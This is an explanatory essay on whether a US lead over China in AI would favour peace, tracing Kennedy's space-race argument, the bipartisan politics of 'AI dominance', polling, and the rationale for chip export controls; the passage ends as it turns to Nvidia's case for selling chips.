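# Whether US leadership over China in AI would lead to peace or war

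## What is the claim that leading in AI decides between peace and war?

The United States and China build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems in the world. Politicians of both American parties hold that the United States must stay ahead, and one reason given is to keep the peace. AI can be used for medicine, trade and defence, but also for attack. The leadership argument is that the leading country will help decide which of these uses prevails, so the United States should lead. A lead is how far one country is ahead of another, which analysts measure either in months of model capability or as a ratio of computing power.

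President John F. Kennedy made this argument about space in 1962, and Ben Buchanan, President Joe Biden's former adviser on AI, applied Kennedy's words to AI in 2025.

### Kennedy's speech at Rice University

Kennedy (1962) argued in *The Space Challenge*, a speech at Rice University in Houston on 12 September, that Americans should pay for a flight to the Moon. He spoke to a crowd of 35,000, according to NASA's *President John F. Kennedy at Rice University*.

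By then the Soviet Union had achieved most of the spaceflight firsts that the public noticed. It launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957. On 12 April 1961 the cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first human in space and orbited the Earth. Three weeks later the American Alan Shepard made a short flight into space without orbiting. The Bay of Pigs, a failed invasion of Cuba by US-backed exiles, happened between the two flights and added to the pressure on Kennedy, according to NASA's *The Decision to Go to the Moon*. Eight days after Gagarin's flight, Kennedy (1961), in *Memorandum for Vice President*, asked Lyndon Johnson whether any space programme promised dramatic results and a chance of winning.

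*Evaluation of Space Program* (Johnson, 1961) contains an early form of the leadership argument. Johnson wrote that other countries would tend to side with whichever power they expected to lead the world, however much they liked American ideals, and that they increasingly judged this by feats in space. He thought an American might reach the Moon first, by 1966 or 1967, but warned that if the United States put off a strong effort, the Soviet lead would grow too large to close. In May 1961, Kennedy asked Congress for a Moon landing before the end of the decade. In August 1962, a month before the Rice speech, the Soviets had two manned ships in orbit at once, which passed within three miles of each other, according to *Time*.

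At Rice, Kennedy argued that technology, including nuclear and space science, has no conscience of its own, so whether it does good or harm depends on people. He said the United States could help decide whether space would be "a sea of peace or a new terrifying theater of war" only if it was pre-eminent.

Kennedy's argument depends mainly on its last step, that the leading country decides how the technology is used and the others do not, and he hardly argued for it. It is close to a truism that people decide how to use a technology, but this step is a claim about power. Johnson's memo gives more of a reason for it than the speech does, namely that allies gather round the expected winner. Kennedy did tell the crowd that Americans had vowed to keep weapons of mass destruction out of space, and that they could keep that vow only by being first.

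Kennedy made the case while admitting that the Soviets led in manned flight and would for some time. In the same speech he pointed out that Americans had built about 40 of the roughly 45 satellites launched in the previous 19 months. Which country was ahead depended on what one counted, and the same is true of AI.

In private he was blunter about his motives. At a White House meeting in November 1962 he told NASA's head, James Webb, "I'm not that interested in space", and explained the spending by the fact that the Soviet Union had made space a test of the two systems. The transcript and commentary are in NASA's *A Historic Meeting on Spaceflight*. Yet he also tried to share the project. He raised a joint Moon mission with the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev in Vienna in June 1961, ten days after announcing the American one, and proposed it again at the United Nations in September 1963. Khrushchev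 showed little interest either time. Kennedy evidently saw no contradiction between trying to win and offering to cooperate. (The two powers did later agree rules for space and for nuclear weapons; how far the American lead explains them is a matter for historians.)

### Buchanan's use of the passage

Buchanan worked in the White House from 2021 to 2025. In March 2025, on *The Ezra Klein Show*, a New York Times podcast, he recalled the Rice passage and said that it applied to AI too: the United States had a part to play in shaping where the technology goes and should not give it up. But he also thought the risks of AI were very large, and he did not want American leadership to exclude work with other countries, including China.

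He could cite his own administration's record for the second point. In October 2023 Biden signed an executive order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), in which he told the government to promote principles of AI safety and security with other nations, "including our competitors". He also defined leadership more broadly than Kennedy had, to include building safeguards and spreading them abroad as well as being ahead technically.

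Later in 2025, Buchanan and Tantum Collins, a former National Security Council official, published the essay *The AI Grand Bargain* (Buchanan and Collins, 2025), which sorted the dangers of AI by how much an American lead would help. A lead would help against authoritarian states that use AI to reshape the world order. It would do much less about a lone user who engineers a deadly pathogen with a model's help, accidents in which a powerful system acts in ways its makers never intended, or mass unemployment. Those dangers could arise inside the leading country.

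Buchanan disclosed in the essay that he advises AI companies, including Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the matter and has made the leadership argument at length. Its policy paper *2028* (2026) compares a world in which democracies hold a large lead with one in which China has caught up, and urges Washington to act to bring about the first.

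### Models, training and compute

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes mainly from a huge set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and only to a small extent from rules that a programmer wrote. Developers set these numbers by training the model. They feed it text, have it predict the next fragment, measure the error, and shift every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. They repeat this an enormous number of times, then train the model further by rewarding answers that people or automatic checks judge to be good. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time, and newer models soon overtake it.

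After training fixes a model's weights, chips use them to calculate a reply to each user's request, which engineers call inference. Training requires a large amount of computing before anyone can use the model, while inference requires computing for every request, so its total grows with the number of users and the length of their tasks. A country short of chips might therefore manage to train a strong model but be unable to offer it to its whole economy or army.

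Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models, and it comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. Models have improved fairly predictably as developers added compute and data. Anthropic calls compute the most important ingredient of frontier AI, and its importance is why American strategy towards China has centred on chips.

Most leading American companies keep the weights of their best models secret and sell access to the models. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download the model, run it on their own machines and alter it, including by removing its safeguards. Nobody can recall the model once it is published. Chinese companies have released many strong open-weight models, though Anthropic reports that they have begun to withhold their best ones.

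Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI to build better AI, up to the point where the process needs no human help. Models already write code and run experiments for the companies that develop them. If each generation of models speeds up work on the next, a lead of a few months could widen on its own, which is much of the reason for the urgency in the debate. Anthropic expects an advantage in compute to compound in this way, because more chips allow more experiments, which lead to better methods and better models, and those models then do more of the research.

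### Five premises

Neither Kennedy nor Buchanan set the argument out in full. For it to show that the United States should seek the lead because its leading will bring peace, all of the following must be true:

1. The United States can win a lead in AI and hold it.
2. A lead in AI turns into military and economic power.
3. That power lets the leader shape the rules by which other countries use AI.
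4. The United States would shape those rules towards peace.
5. Seeking the lead does not itself bring about a war, or a loss of human control over AI.

Each can fail while the other four stand, and any one failure is enough to sink the conclusion.

AI has no equivalent of the July 1969 Moon landing, which settled for good who had got there first. The country behind can catch up by buying or building more chips, copying published methods, or stealing a model's weights, which would spare it the cost of training. Buchanan and Collins expect Chinese spies to attempt such a theft. *The Myth of the AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, argues that neither country can achieve true dominance, and faults the Trump administration for treating AI as a contest with a single finish line. Anthropic also rejects the idea of a finish line, but holds that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12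 to 24 months in frontier capability if they act soon. If no lead lasts, any influence that comes with it will lapse before other countries have agreed to anything.

A long lead in AI might still yield little power. President Donald Trump's National Security Strategy, however, predicts that AI "will decide the future of military power". *AI and Grand Strategy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes this alongside Vladimir Putin's 2017 remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. Anthropic expects a government to deploy a new model's military capabilities within weeks. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disputes this in *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his newsletter ChinAI. He has studied more than ten general-purpose technologies and found that electricity, for one, took decades to change armed forces, though he allows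 that recursive self-improvement could make AI an exception. A commentary in Just Security similarly argues that the country with the best models will not necessarily gain the most from them. Buchanan and Collins note that Britain and France invented the tank but Germany mastered its use first, an example that counts against their own side, or at least warns it.

Power over rules is another separate matter. Other countries may adopt the leader's technical standards, come to depend on its products, or give way to its armed forces. Buchanan and Collins fear that if Washington loses the lead, China's security services could shape global standards to fit Chinese censorship. Ding doubts that technology spreads a country's politics so reliably. He thinks this fear repeats, in reverse, the mistake many Americans made when they expected the internet to spread democracy. Products can also combine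 technology from both countries. For example, the American start-up Perplexity has let its subscribers use a model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

If Kennedy's first premise is right and technology has no conscience, the effect of a US lead in AI depends on who holds office in Washington and what they choose to do with it. Anthropic bases its case on the difference between political systems, and its evidence is largely about repression, such as the mass surveillance of minorities in Xinjiang. That is good evidence about how the Chinese Communist Party might govern with AI, but weaker evidence about war, since a country can be free at home and still use a military advantage aggressively abroad.

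Pursuing the lead might itself cause harm. China's leaders could fear falling permanently behind and take risks they would otherwise avoid. Companies that fear being overtaken could release systems they have not properly tested. Anthropic cites the second danger as a reason to seek a larger lead, arguing that developers will cut corners in a close race but will have time to be careful if the margin is comfortable. Ding is not convinced that a big American lead is safer, and notes that tighter chip controls make it harder to cooperate with China on safety. If pursuing the lead caused a war, it would defeat the purpose even if the other four premises were sound.

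The argument needs all five premises to be true, so modest doubts about each one add up quickly. A reader who thinks each premise is 80% likely, assuming the earlier ones are true, should put the chance that all five are true at about one in three (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). That would not by itself show that the United States should stop trying to lead, because a policymaker has to compare the odds of peace under a US lead, a Chinese lead and a tie.

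### Securing peace and having a say

The five premises support the strong claim that if the United States leads, AI will serve peace. Kennedy made a weaker claim. His words "only if" and "help decide" mean that the country must lead to have a say in the outcome, not that leading would guarantee peace.

Defenders of the leadership argument shift between a weaker claim and a stronger one. Anthropic mostly makes the weaker claim, that democracies need a lead in AI to get good terms from authoritarian states. Buchanan and Collins come closer to the stronger claim, though only for one kind of danger, when they write that a larger American lead can avert the authoritarian uses of AI.

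The weaker claim avoids some of the objections above because it does not depend on the United States getting its way. But it justifies a policy only if a lead is within reach, pursuing it does not end in disaster, and there is some reason to think that Americans would use their say well. Unlike the strong claim, it also assumes that a country that trails has no say, which is hard to believe if taken literally. Chinese developers trail, yet their open-weight models run on machines all over the world, and Anthropic itself wants safety talks with Chinese experts while China is behind.

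A more defensible version of the claim is that the further ahead a country is, the more say it has. Anthropic takes roughly this view when it says that talks with China are most likely to succeed while the American lead is large. But a bigger lead would then have to be worth its extra cost and risk, and the Rice passage is no help in judging whether a two-year lead would give the United States much more of a say than a six-month one.

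## How did staying ahead of China become a goal of both parties?

Kennedy never said how far ahead the United States had to be. In AI, the lead that the US government officially seeks has grown since 2021 from two generations of chips to "global dominance". Few politicians in either party dispute the goal of staying ahead, but they use it to argue for very different policies.

### From two generations ahead to dominance

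Congress set up a commission on AI and national security through a defence bill in 2018. Members of Congress and the secretaries of defence and commerce chose the commissioners, as The Washington Times (2021) reported. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired it. Several other commissioners came from companies that sell computing: Safra Catz ran Oracle, Andrew Jassy ran Amazon's cloud business and Eric Horvitz was Microsoft's chief scientific officer. The commissioners approved their report unanimously on 1 March 2021, according to Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021).

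The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's *Final Report* warned that China could overtake the United States as the world leader in AI within a decade. It argued that AI was unlike the race to the Moon, and that even electricity was a poor comparison, because a machine that perceives and acts faster than a person gives its owner an advantage in every field. It recommended that Washington spend $32 billion a year on non-defence AI research by 2026 and coordinate controls on chipmaking equipment with allies. It also said the United States should stay at least two generations ahead of China in chips. Each generation has smaller and more efficient circuits than the last, and usually takes two or three years to develop.

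They wrote that the United States could compete "without ending collaborative AI research and severing all technology commerce", a line quoted in the South China Morning Post's *US must face artificial intelligence competition from China*. They also wanted Washington to talk to its rivals about how AI might destabilise a crisis, and to seek Chinese and Russian commitments that only humans would authorise the use of nuclear weapons.

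Eighteen months later, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, dropped the goal of a fixed lead. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) told a September summit that the old "sliding scale", under which America needed to be only a couple of generations ahead, no longer suited the times. He said America "must maintain as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that Schmidt founded after the commission closed, hosted the summit.

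This change mattered because a government that aims to be two generations ahead can sell its rival anything older than that and relax once the gap is wide enough, while one that wants the largest possible lead can never relax and has to justify every sale. Sullivan also saw a new use for export controls. He argued that sanctions on Russia had shown that controls could hurt an adversary and over time weaken its forces, as well as keep technology out of its hands. He was speaking of chips, though, and did not claim that the same rule should govern AI models. Three weeks later the administration restricted sales of advanced chips to China.

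Biden applied the goal to AI as a whole in his October 2024 *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. His first objective was for the United States to lead the world's development of "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI". He made it a national security priority to let foreign AI experts work in the country, told agencies to speed up the building of data centres and power supplies, and ordered more work against foreign spies. He also made the government's AI Safety Institute the contact point for companies willing to have new models tested. He wrote that success would depend on American leadership in setting global norms as well as on American technology.

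Introducing the memorandum at the National War College, Sullivan also warned that a country with the best models could still lose to one that put its models to work faster. He argued that safety rules would speed adoption because officers hesitate to use systems they do not trust, and he cited early railway safety standards, which had allowed trains to run faster. He also defended talking to China about AI risk, which American officials had done in Geneva that May.

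Trump kept the goal of US leadership in AI but dropped much of the rest of Biden's AI policy. The White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which he signed three days after taking office, made it national policy to preserve and extend American "global AI dominance", for the sake of national security, a competitive economy and human flourishing. Peace was not among the stated purposes, although one could argue that national security includes it. Trump had already revoked Biden's 2023 order on safe AI, and he now told agencies to suspend, revise or rescind anything done under it that stood in the way of the new policy.

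In July 2025, Trump's White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which describes a race for dominance with China and others, to be won through lighter regulation, more data centres and electricity, and exports of American AI to allies. A few items resemble Biden's policies, such as research into how models work and how to control them, government testing of frontier models for security risks, and stricter enforcement of the chip rules. Trump's statement in the plan called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", according to Global Government Forum's *US federal government launches action plan to ‘win AI race’*. That goes well beyond Kennedy's words, which required only that the US have a say in the outcome.

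Democrats in the Senate were willing to build on the plan. In November 2025 Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, and Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced a resolution on American "dominance" in AI with two more senators from each party. According to *Senators Coons, Cotton introduce resolution to affirm America's artificial intelligence dominance* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025), the resolution reaffirms the plan's aim of winning the race, praises efforts to deny China advanced chips, and asks the government to ensure that American companies can buy scarce chips before Chinese companies can. It expresses an opinion and does not change any law. Coons's office put the American advantage in computing power at between 43 and 120 times China's, a range too wide to give much idea of the size of the lead.

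### Where the parties part

By 2026 the "AI race" had become a stock phrase in Congress. *Winning the AI 'arms race' holds appeal for both parties*, published by Roll Call, collected examples from that winter and spring. One House committee named a January hearing "Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party". At another hearing, Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, complained that members kept repeating the line and asked what strategies they had. Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, gave the reasoning behind the race at a Senate Banking Committee hearing in June. He said that the military high ground would belong to whichever country led in AI, and that this country would also "set the terms of the world's economy" (Quaggin 2026, *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America*). Banks asserted that a lead brings power and that power brings control over rules,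 two of the premises that most need evidence.

One Republican, Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, came close to Kennedy's reasoning. In remarks reported in *US ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest* (Quaggin, 2026), he compared AI to the spider that bit Peter Parker, saying it could create a superhero or a supervillain depending on what people did. But he then cast America as the hero and China as the villain, whereas Kennedy had left open what his own country would do with the technology.

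Politicians cite the AI race with China in support of very different bills. Republicans have used it to argue for coal power for data centres, faster building permits and a waiver of environmental rules for mineral refineries. Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, told Roll Call that the competition was real but that politicians used it "to unlock" other policies, such as overriding state AI laws, and that these should be judged on their own merits.

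The two administrations differ most clearly on domestic regulation. Biden's officials presented testing and standards as part of leading in AI. According to Trump's plan, the country can keep its lead only if companies are free of "bureaucratic red tape." When heads of AI companies called in September 2026 for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, Trump objected that China would gain an advantage (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Associated Press).

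The White House is at odds with much of Congress, including some Republicans, over selling chips to China. The Trump administration has allowed sales of certain less advanced AI chips. Gregory Meeks of New York, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, told the January hearing that this was giving away America's advantages, and promoted his own bill to restrict sales of the most advanced chips. Mast, the committee's Republican chairman, also called it "nonsensical" to give China any advantage. Members of both parties support some measures against chip smuggling.

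Meeks also accused the administration of using export controls as "a bargaining chip in tariff negotiations with China". Stephan Lang, a former American ambassador for technology policy who is now at CSIS, described two theories that could lie behind chip policy. The first is that the United States should prevent China from developing the technology, and the second is that it should sell to China to keep it dependent on American products. The second theory gives the White House a legitimate reason to allow some sales, but it does not answer Meeks, because what Beijing offers on tariffs has no bearing on how much a chip would help China's army or how dependent it would make Chinese companies. If Washington will relax a control in exchange for a trade concession, allies that gave up their own sales at its request have reason to question whether the controls were ever meant to protect security.

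### What companies told the Senate, and what they gain

Executives had been making the case for an American lead before these hearings. Rachel Leach studied how they did it in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), which covers six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, when Democrats controlled the Senate. She went through 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses, grouped passages of one to six lines into themes, and looked for beliefs about AI that witnesses and senators shared.

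She found three: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and "AI nationalism", her term for the belief that American companies promote the country's culture, values and interests by building AI. In this view, light regulation is the American way and heavier regulation seems foreign. Rijul Gupta, who runs the start-up DeepMedia, warned senators against the "Chinese model approach" of state control. Christina Montgomery of IBM asked for rules on particular uses of AI rather than on the technology itself. William Dally, chief scientist of the chip maker Nvidia, asked senators to weigh security and misuse against preserving the American lead. Coons, who later co-wrote the dominance resolution, asked how to promote AI that strengthens open markets and democracy, since China was insisting on AI that reinforced Communist Party values.

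The study is good evidence that both industry and senators talked this way. It is weaker evidence of how common such talk was, because Leach quotes representative passages and does not count them. She is also a declared critic of the industry, and a reader with other views might have sorted some passages differently. Her claim that senators took up the idea after industry witnesses presented it does not fit her own examples very well. Coons spoke at the first hearing, before Dally or Gupta had testified. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas had warned about ceding AI leadership to China as early as 2016, according to Roll Call. Politicians hardly needed executives to make them worry about China, though executives did give them reasons not to regulate the industry.

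Companies that build AI models and companies that make chips want different things from the race. American developers benefit when China cannot buy the best chips, because their Chinese rivals have less computing power to train and run competing models, and fewer buyers compete for the chips American developers need. The Coons–Cotton resolution would have Washington guarantee them that advantage. Overriding state laws would spare them from following dozens of different sets of rules, and faster permits would let them build data centres sooner.

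Nvidia, by contrast, gains from looser export controls. When Washington blocks its sales to China, it loses revenue and Chinese chip makers can fill the gap. Dally told the Senate that the AI genie was "already out of the bottle", since anyone can read the algorithms and send the software anywhere. That is an argument against restrictions in general, as one would expect from a company that sells chips. Both industries can claim to be defending the American lead because developers mean a lead in models, while Nvidia also means a lead in the world chip market, which it needs sales to keep.

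The 2021 commission had a similar conflict of interest. It proposed a national research facility that would rely partly on cloud computing, which several commissioners' companies sold. The commission and the companies may still be right about China, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had nothing to gain. For the same reason, the developers' calls in 2026 for a slowdown deserve more weight than their earlier warnings about red tape. A rule that binds every company may benefit the biggest ones, but they asked for it even though the president opposed it and was offering them the opposite.

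### Opponents on the left and right

The most direct challenge in Congress came from Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas in September 2026. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, defines superintelligence as AI that either matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or is capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would ban anyone from developing or deploying such a system, and would pause all other advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and a process for reviewing models. Individuals who broke the law would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face what the sponsors call "the corporate death penalty".

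The two men would also make it American policy to seek international agreements and use export controls to stop anyone in the world from building superintelligence. So even the leading opponents of the race would keep export controls, the race's main tool, but for a different purpose. The obvious objection is that an American pause would begin at once, while a treaty with China might take years or never come. Export controls could cover some of that gap, but only if they really slow China down.

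*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reported that the bill faced long odds in the Republican-controlled Congress, which had struggled to agree on much milder rules. The bill has not become law, but several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI who was among them, said that superintelligence could go "either extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games".

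Trump also has critics in his own party, who object mostly for domestic reasons. The Daily Herald named Governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas and Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri among the Republicans who think the party could lose its populist appeal because of AI's rapid growth. Some of them want regulation to protect jobs, teenagers who use chatbots, and households whose electricity bills have risen because of data centres. Steve Bannon, an architect of Trump's political movement, has gone further. Fortune (2025) wrote that he had "all but declared war on AI", partly on religious grounds. A Trump adviser told Fortune that the party wanted to win the AI race but had not really figured out what winning meant.

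DeSantis and Hawley object to the harm the race does to Americans, a view one can hold while still wanting to beat China. Sanders and Casar reject the race's most ambitious goal.

### What voters choose

Most Americans favor safety over speed when pollsters ask them to choose. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reported a 2025 Gallup survey, co-sponsored by Schmidt's think tank, in which 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly. Only 9% wanted the fastest possible development even if it meant fewer such rules, and 11% were unsure. Support for keeping the rules was nearly as high among Republicans (79%) as among Democrats (88%). The wording contributed to this result, because the question asked people whether to keep or cut safety rules and did not mention China. In the same survey,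 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries.

Naming China does not seem to reverse the result. In April 2026, the polling company Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters whether they wanted stricter rules even if China might take the lead, and a majority did (Swartz, 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). Republicans were less keen, but more of them favoured stricter rules on those terms than opposed them. A year earlier, the company had found that majorities wanted to keep America's lead and to slow China's progress.

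Voters want both things but rank safety higher when they cannot have both. A poll that asked about each goal separately showed similar priorities. In September 2026 the AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly under half said the same of competing with China, according to Ortutay and Sanders. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% in the same poll thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while only 8% thought it was developing too slowly. On handling AI, 39% trusted neither party, 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% trusted the Republicans more.

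These results do not show support for Sanders and Casar. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found in the same month that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it.

The public is also more divided by party over US leadership in AI than Congress is. According to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43% of adults said in June that it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world leader in AI. That included 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats, counting people who lean towards each party. The gap by age was even wider, with 56% of people over 64 saying so and 26% of those under 30. Democratic politicians who speak of dominance are more enthusiastic about it than most of their voters.

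None of the trade-off questions told respondents what losing the lead would mean. People might have answered differently if they believed war or Chinese domination would follow. Many may also have thought they were giving up little. Pew Research Center found that 36% of Americans believed China was already more advanced in AI, three times the share who thought the United States was, and another third did not know.

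## Why does the strategy centre on chips?

Biden and leading members of both parties in Congress all chose to hold China back by limiting the chips it can get. Besides the computing power that chips provide, AI developers need training data, algorithms (the designs and methods that turn data into a working model) and skilled people. Washington could have tried to keep any of these from China instead.

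### Compute compared with data, algorithms and talent

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute matters a great deal to frontier models, and that governments can control it more easily than anything else that goes into them.

The compute used to train notable AI systems doubled about every six months after 2010 and grew some 350 million times in 13 years. The computing that a dollar buys took two years or more to double, so most of the growth came from developers buying more chips. They kept buying because a language model's error in predicting text falls as compute grows, following a power law: error ≈ a × C^(−b), where C is the compute and a and b are constants that researchers measure. In early experiments, b was about 0.05, so ten times the compute cuts the error by about 11% (10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89).

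Even a small fall in error can bring a large gain in what a model can do. The formula does not reliably predict particular skills, which sometimes improve suddenly. So nobody can work out from a tenfold gap in compute how much less capable the weaker country's models will be.

Compute is also easier to withhold than algorithms, data or talent. Anyone can copy a published algorithm or dataset at almost no cost, and the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s. Talent is hard to measure, and free countries limit how far officials can interfere with where people work and what they study. A chip is a physical object that only its holder can use or rent out. Officials can count chips and measure how many operations each performs per second. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, in buildings that use as much electricity as tens of thousands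 of American homes. These buildings usually show up on satellite images, though a government could put one underground, and nobody can tell from a photograph what the chips are running.

AI chips are also a tiny share of all chips produced, about one in 400,000 in 2022 according to an estimate by Sastry and colleagues. A government can therefore restrict them without affecting phones, cars or washing machines.

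Controlling compute has limits, however. Algorithms improve, so each year it takes less compute to reach a given level of ability. Chip controls therefore delay a country from reaching that level but don't prevent it. Some specialised models also need little compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a hundredth of the compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. Controls on large quantities of chips would do little to stop someone from building a similar model that helped design a pathogen.

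Sastry and colleagues do not endorse American policy towards China either. They call cutting off compute "a blunt instrument" and warn that it encourages China to build a supply chain free of American involvement, which would deprive Washington of its means of control. Five of the 19 authors worked at OpenAI, which needs vast amounts of compute, but most of the others came from universities and research institutes.

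### How an AI chip is made

A handful of companies dominate the supply of advanced AI chips, and almost all of them are in the United States or countries friendly to it.

Nvidia, a Californian company, designs the chips but leaves the manufacturing to others. It started with graphics processors, which perform many simple calculations at once, and training a model requires much the same kind of computation. Sastry and colleagues put its share of the market for such chips in data centres at over 90%. Its software may be harder to copy than its circuits. Nvidia spent about 20 years on CUDA, the system programmers use to write code for its chips, and developers who switch to another company's chips have to rework much of that code. Still, buyers have more alternatives at the design stage than at any other. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, as does the Chinese telecoms company Huawei,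 whose AI chips are called Ascend.

TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of the world's advanced chips, including Nvidia's. Its factories build billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do the calculating, on thin discs of silicon. The industry labels each generation of chips in nanometres, and a smaller number means a more advanced process, though it no longer matches the size of anything on the chip. In 2020 TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for chips at 10 nanometres and below, and Samsung had the rest. A competitor needs billions of dollars and years of practice, because a small flaw in any of hundreds of steps can ruin a chip.

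Chips are easier to control when one manufacturer dominates, but a single lapse can then do great damage. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) describes how TSMC made about three million pieces of silicon for Huawei's AI chips after a Chinese company ordered them on Huawei's behalf. These gave China as much computing power as a million Nvidia H100 chips. Estimates of smuggling at the time were only in the tens of thousands of chips.

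TSMC in turn depends on ASML, a Dutch company that makes lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon. Finer patterns need shorter wavelengths. ASML's most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 nanometres for the older deep ultraviolet machines. The EUV machines produce their light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machines steer it with mirrors in a vacuum. Developing them took decades and billions of dollars, and no other company sells EUV machines. China cannot legally buy one. Its factories can make 7-nanometre chips with the older machines by printing each layer several times, but this is slower and spoils more chips.

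The last component is high-bandwidth memory. To produce each fragment of an answer, a processor must fetch a model's weights from memory, and it often spends more time waiting for them than calculating. Manufacturers reduce the wait by stacking memory chips and placing the stack beside the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of this memory. China cannot yet make it at scale, according to Anthropic, but RAND reported in 2025 that, after news of coming restrictions leaked, Chinese companies had stockpiled enough for the next few years.

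Memory and the machines that make chips may matter more than Nvidia's sales to China, as Miller, Heim and Schneider (2025) discussed in the podcast *H20s to China + 15% with Chris Miller and Lennart Heim*. Most of the public argument is about those sales, but a country that buys the machines can keep making chips of its own.

### The case for denying China chips

In written testimony to a Senate subcommittee in December 2025, Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, argued that compute was the only important resource in which China clearly lagged (Chhabra 2025, *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*). China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times what the United States added, and it keeps about twice as much capacity as it needs. It also trains far more scientists and engineers. But the best American-designed chips were about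 four times as capable as the best Chinese ones, and their makers probably produced a hundred times as many. Chhabra concluded that access to chips and chipmaking tools was the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap.

He thought chipmaking tools were the most durable source of leverage, because a buyer can stockpile or smuggle chips but would struggle to smuggle a whole production line and keep it running without foreign parts and technicians.

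Chinese developers have produced excellent models, but RAND argues that a shortage of chips still limits a country's ability to train and run them. It compares such a country to a company with one production line, which can make a product as good as that of a rival with ten but cannot make as many units or try out as many new products.

Anthropic built on this reasoning in *2028*. It argues that a developer with more chips gains more from a better algorithm and can run more of the experiments needed to find one. Chinese engineers are inventive, in Anthropic's view, but this limits how far they could make up for scarce chips with cleverer algorithms, as some people expect them to. Anthropic also expects the advantage from having more chips to compound as models take over more of the research, so it thinks people may look back on 2026 as America's opportunity to pull far ahead.

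It then describes two versions of 2028. In one, Washington has stopped chip smuggling, cut off Chinese companies' access to American chips in foreign data centres, tightened the rules on chipmaking tools and curbed distillation. American models are one to two years ahead. If an American company releases a model as big an advance as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which alarmed security experts in April 2026 with its ability to find and exploit software flaws, China doesn't have an equivalent until 2029 or 2030. Democracies use the time to repair their systems and agree on rules, and their lead attracts more allies.

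In the other version, Washington does little and Chinese models are only months behind American ones. China puts its models to use faster than the United States does, across its economy and armed forces. It also wins customers in poorer countries with cheap data centres full of Chinese chips, which it can spare for export because its own developers are using American chips.

The scenarios show how the argument fits together, but they are not evidence that it is right. Anthropic chose the assumptions, and in both scenarios American policy largely determines how far China gets. The part of the argument about experiments is the most convincing, since developers in both countries complain that they lack compute.

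Anthropic clearly stands to gain from limiting its Chinese competitors' compute, but it has also given up some business. In September 2025 it barred majority Chinese-owned companies from using its models anywhere in the world. Chhabra presented this as putting national security ahead of near-term profit.

### The case for selling

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, was the most prominent advocate of selling chips to China. He resigned as chief executive in November 2026 but held about 3.6% of the company, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in big blow to AI boom* (2026). He gave his fullest defence of these sales in an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

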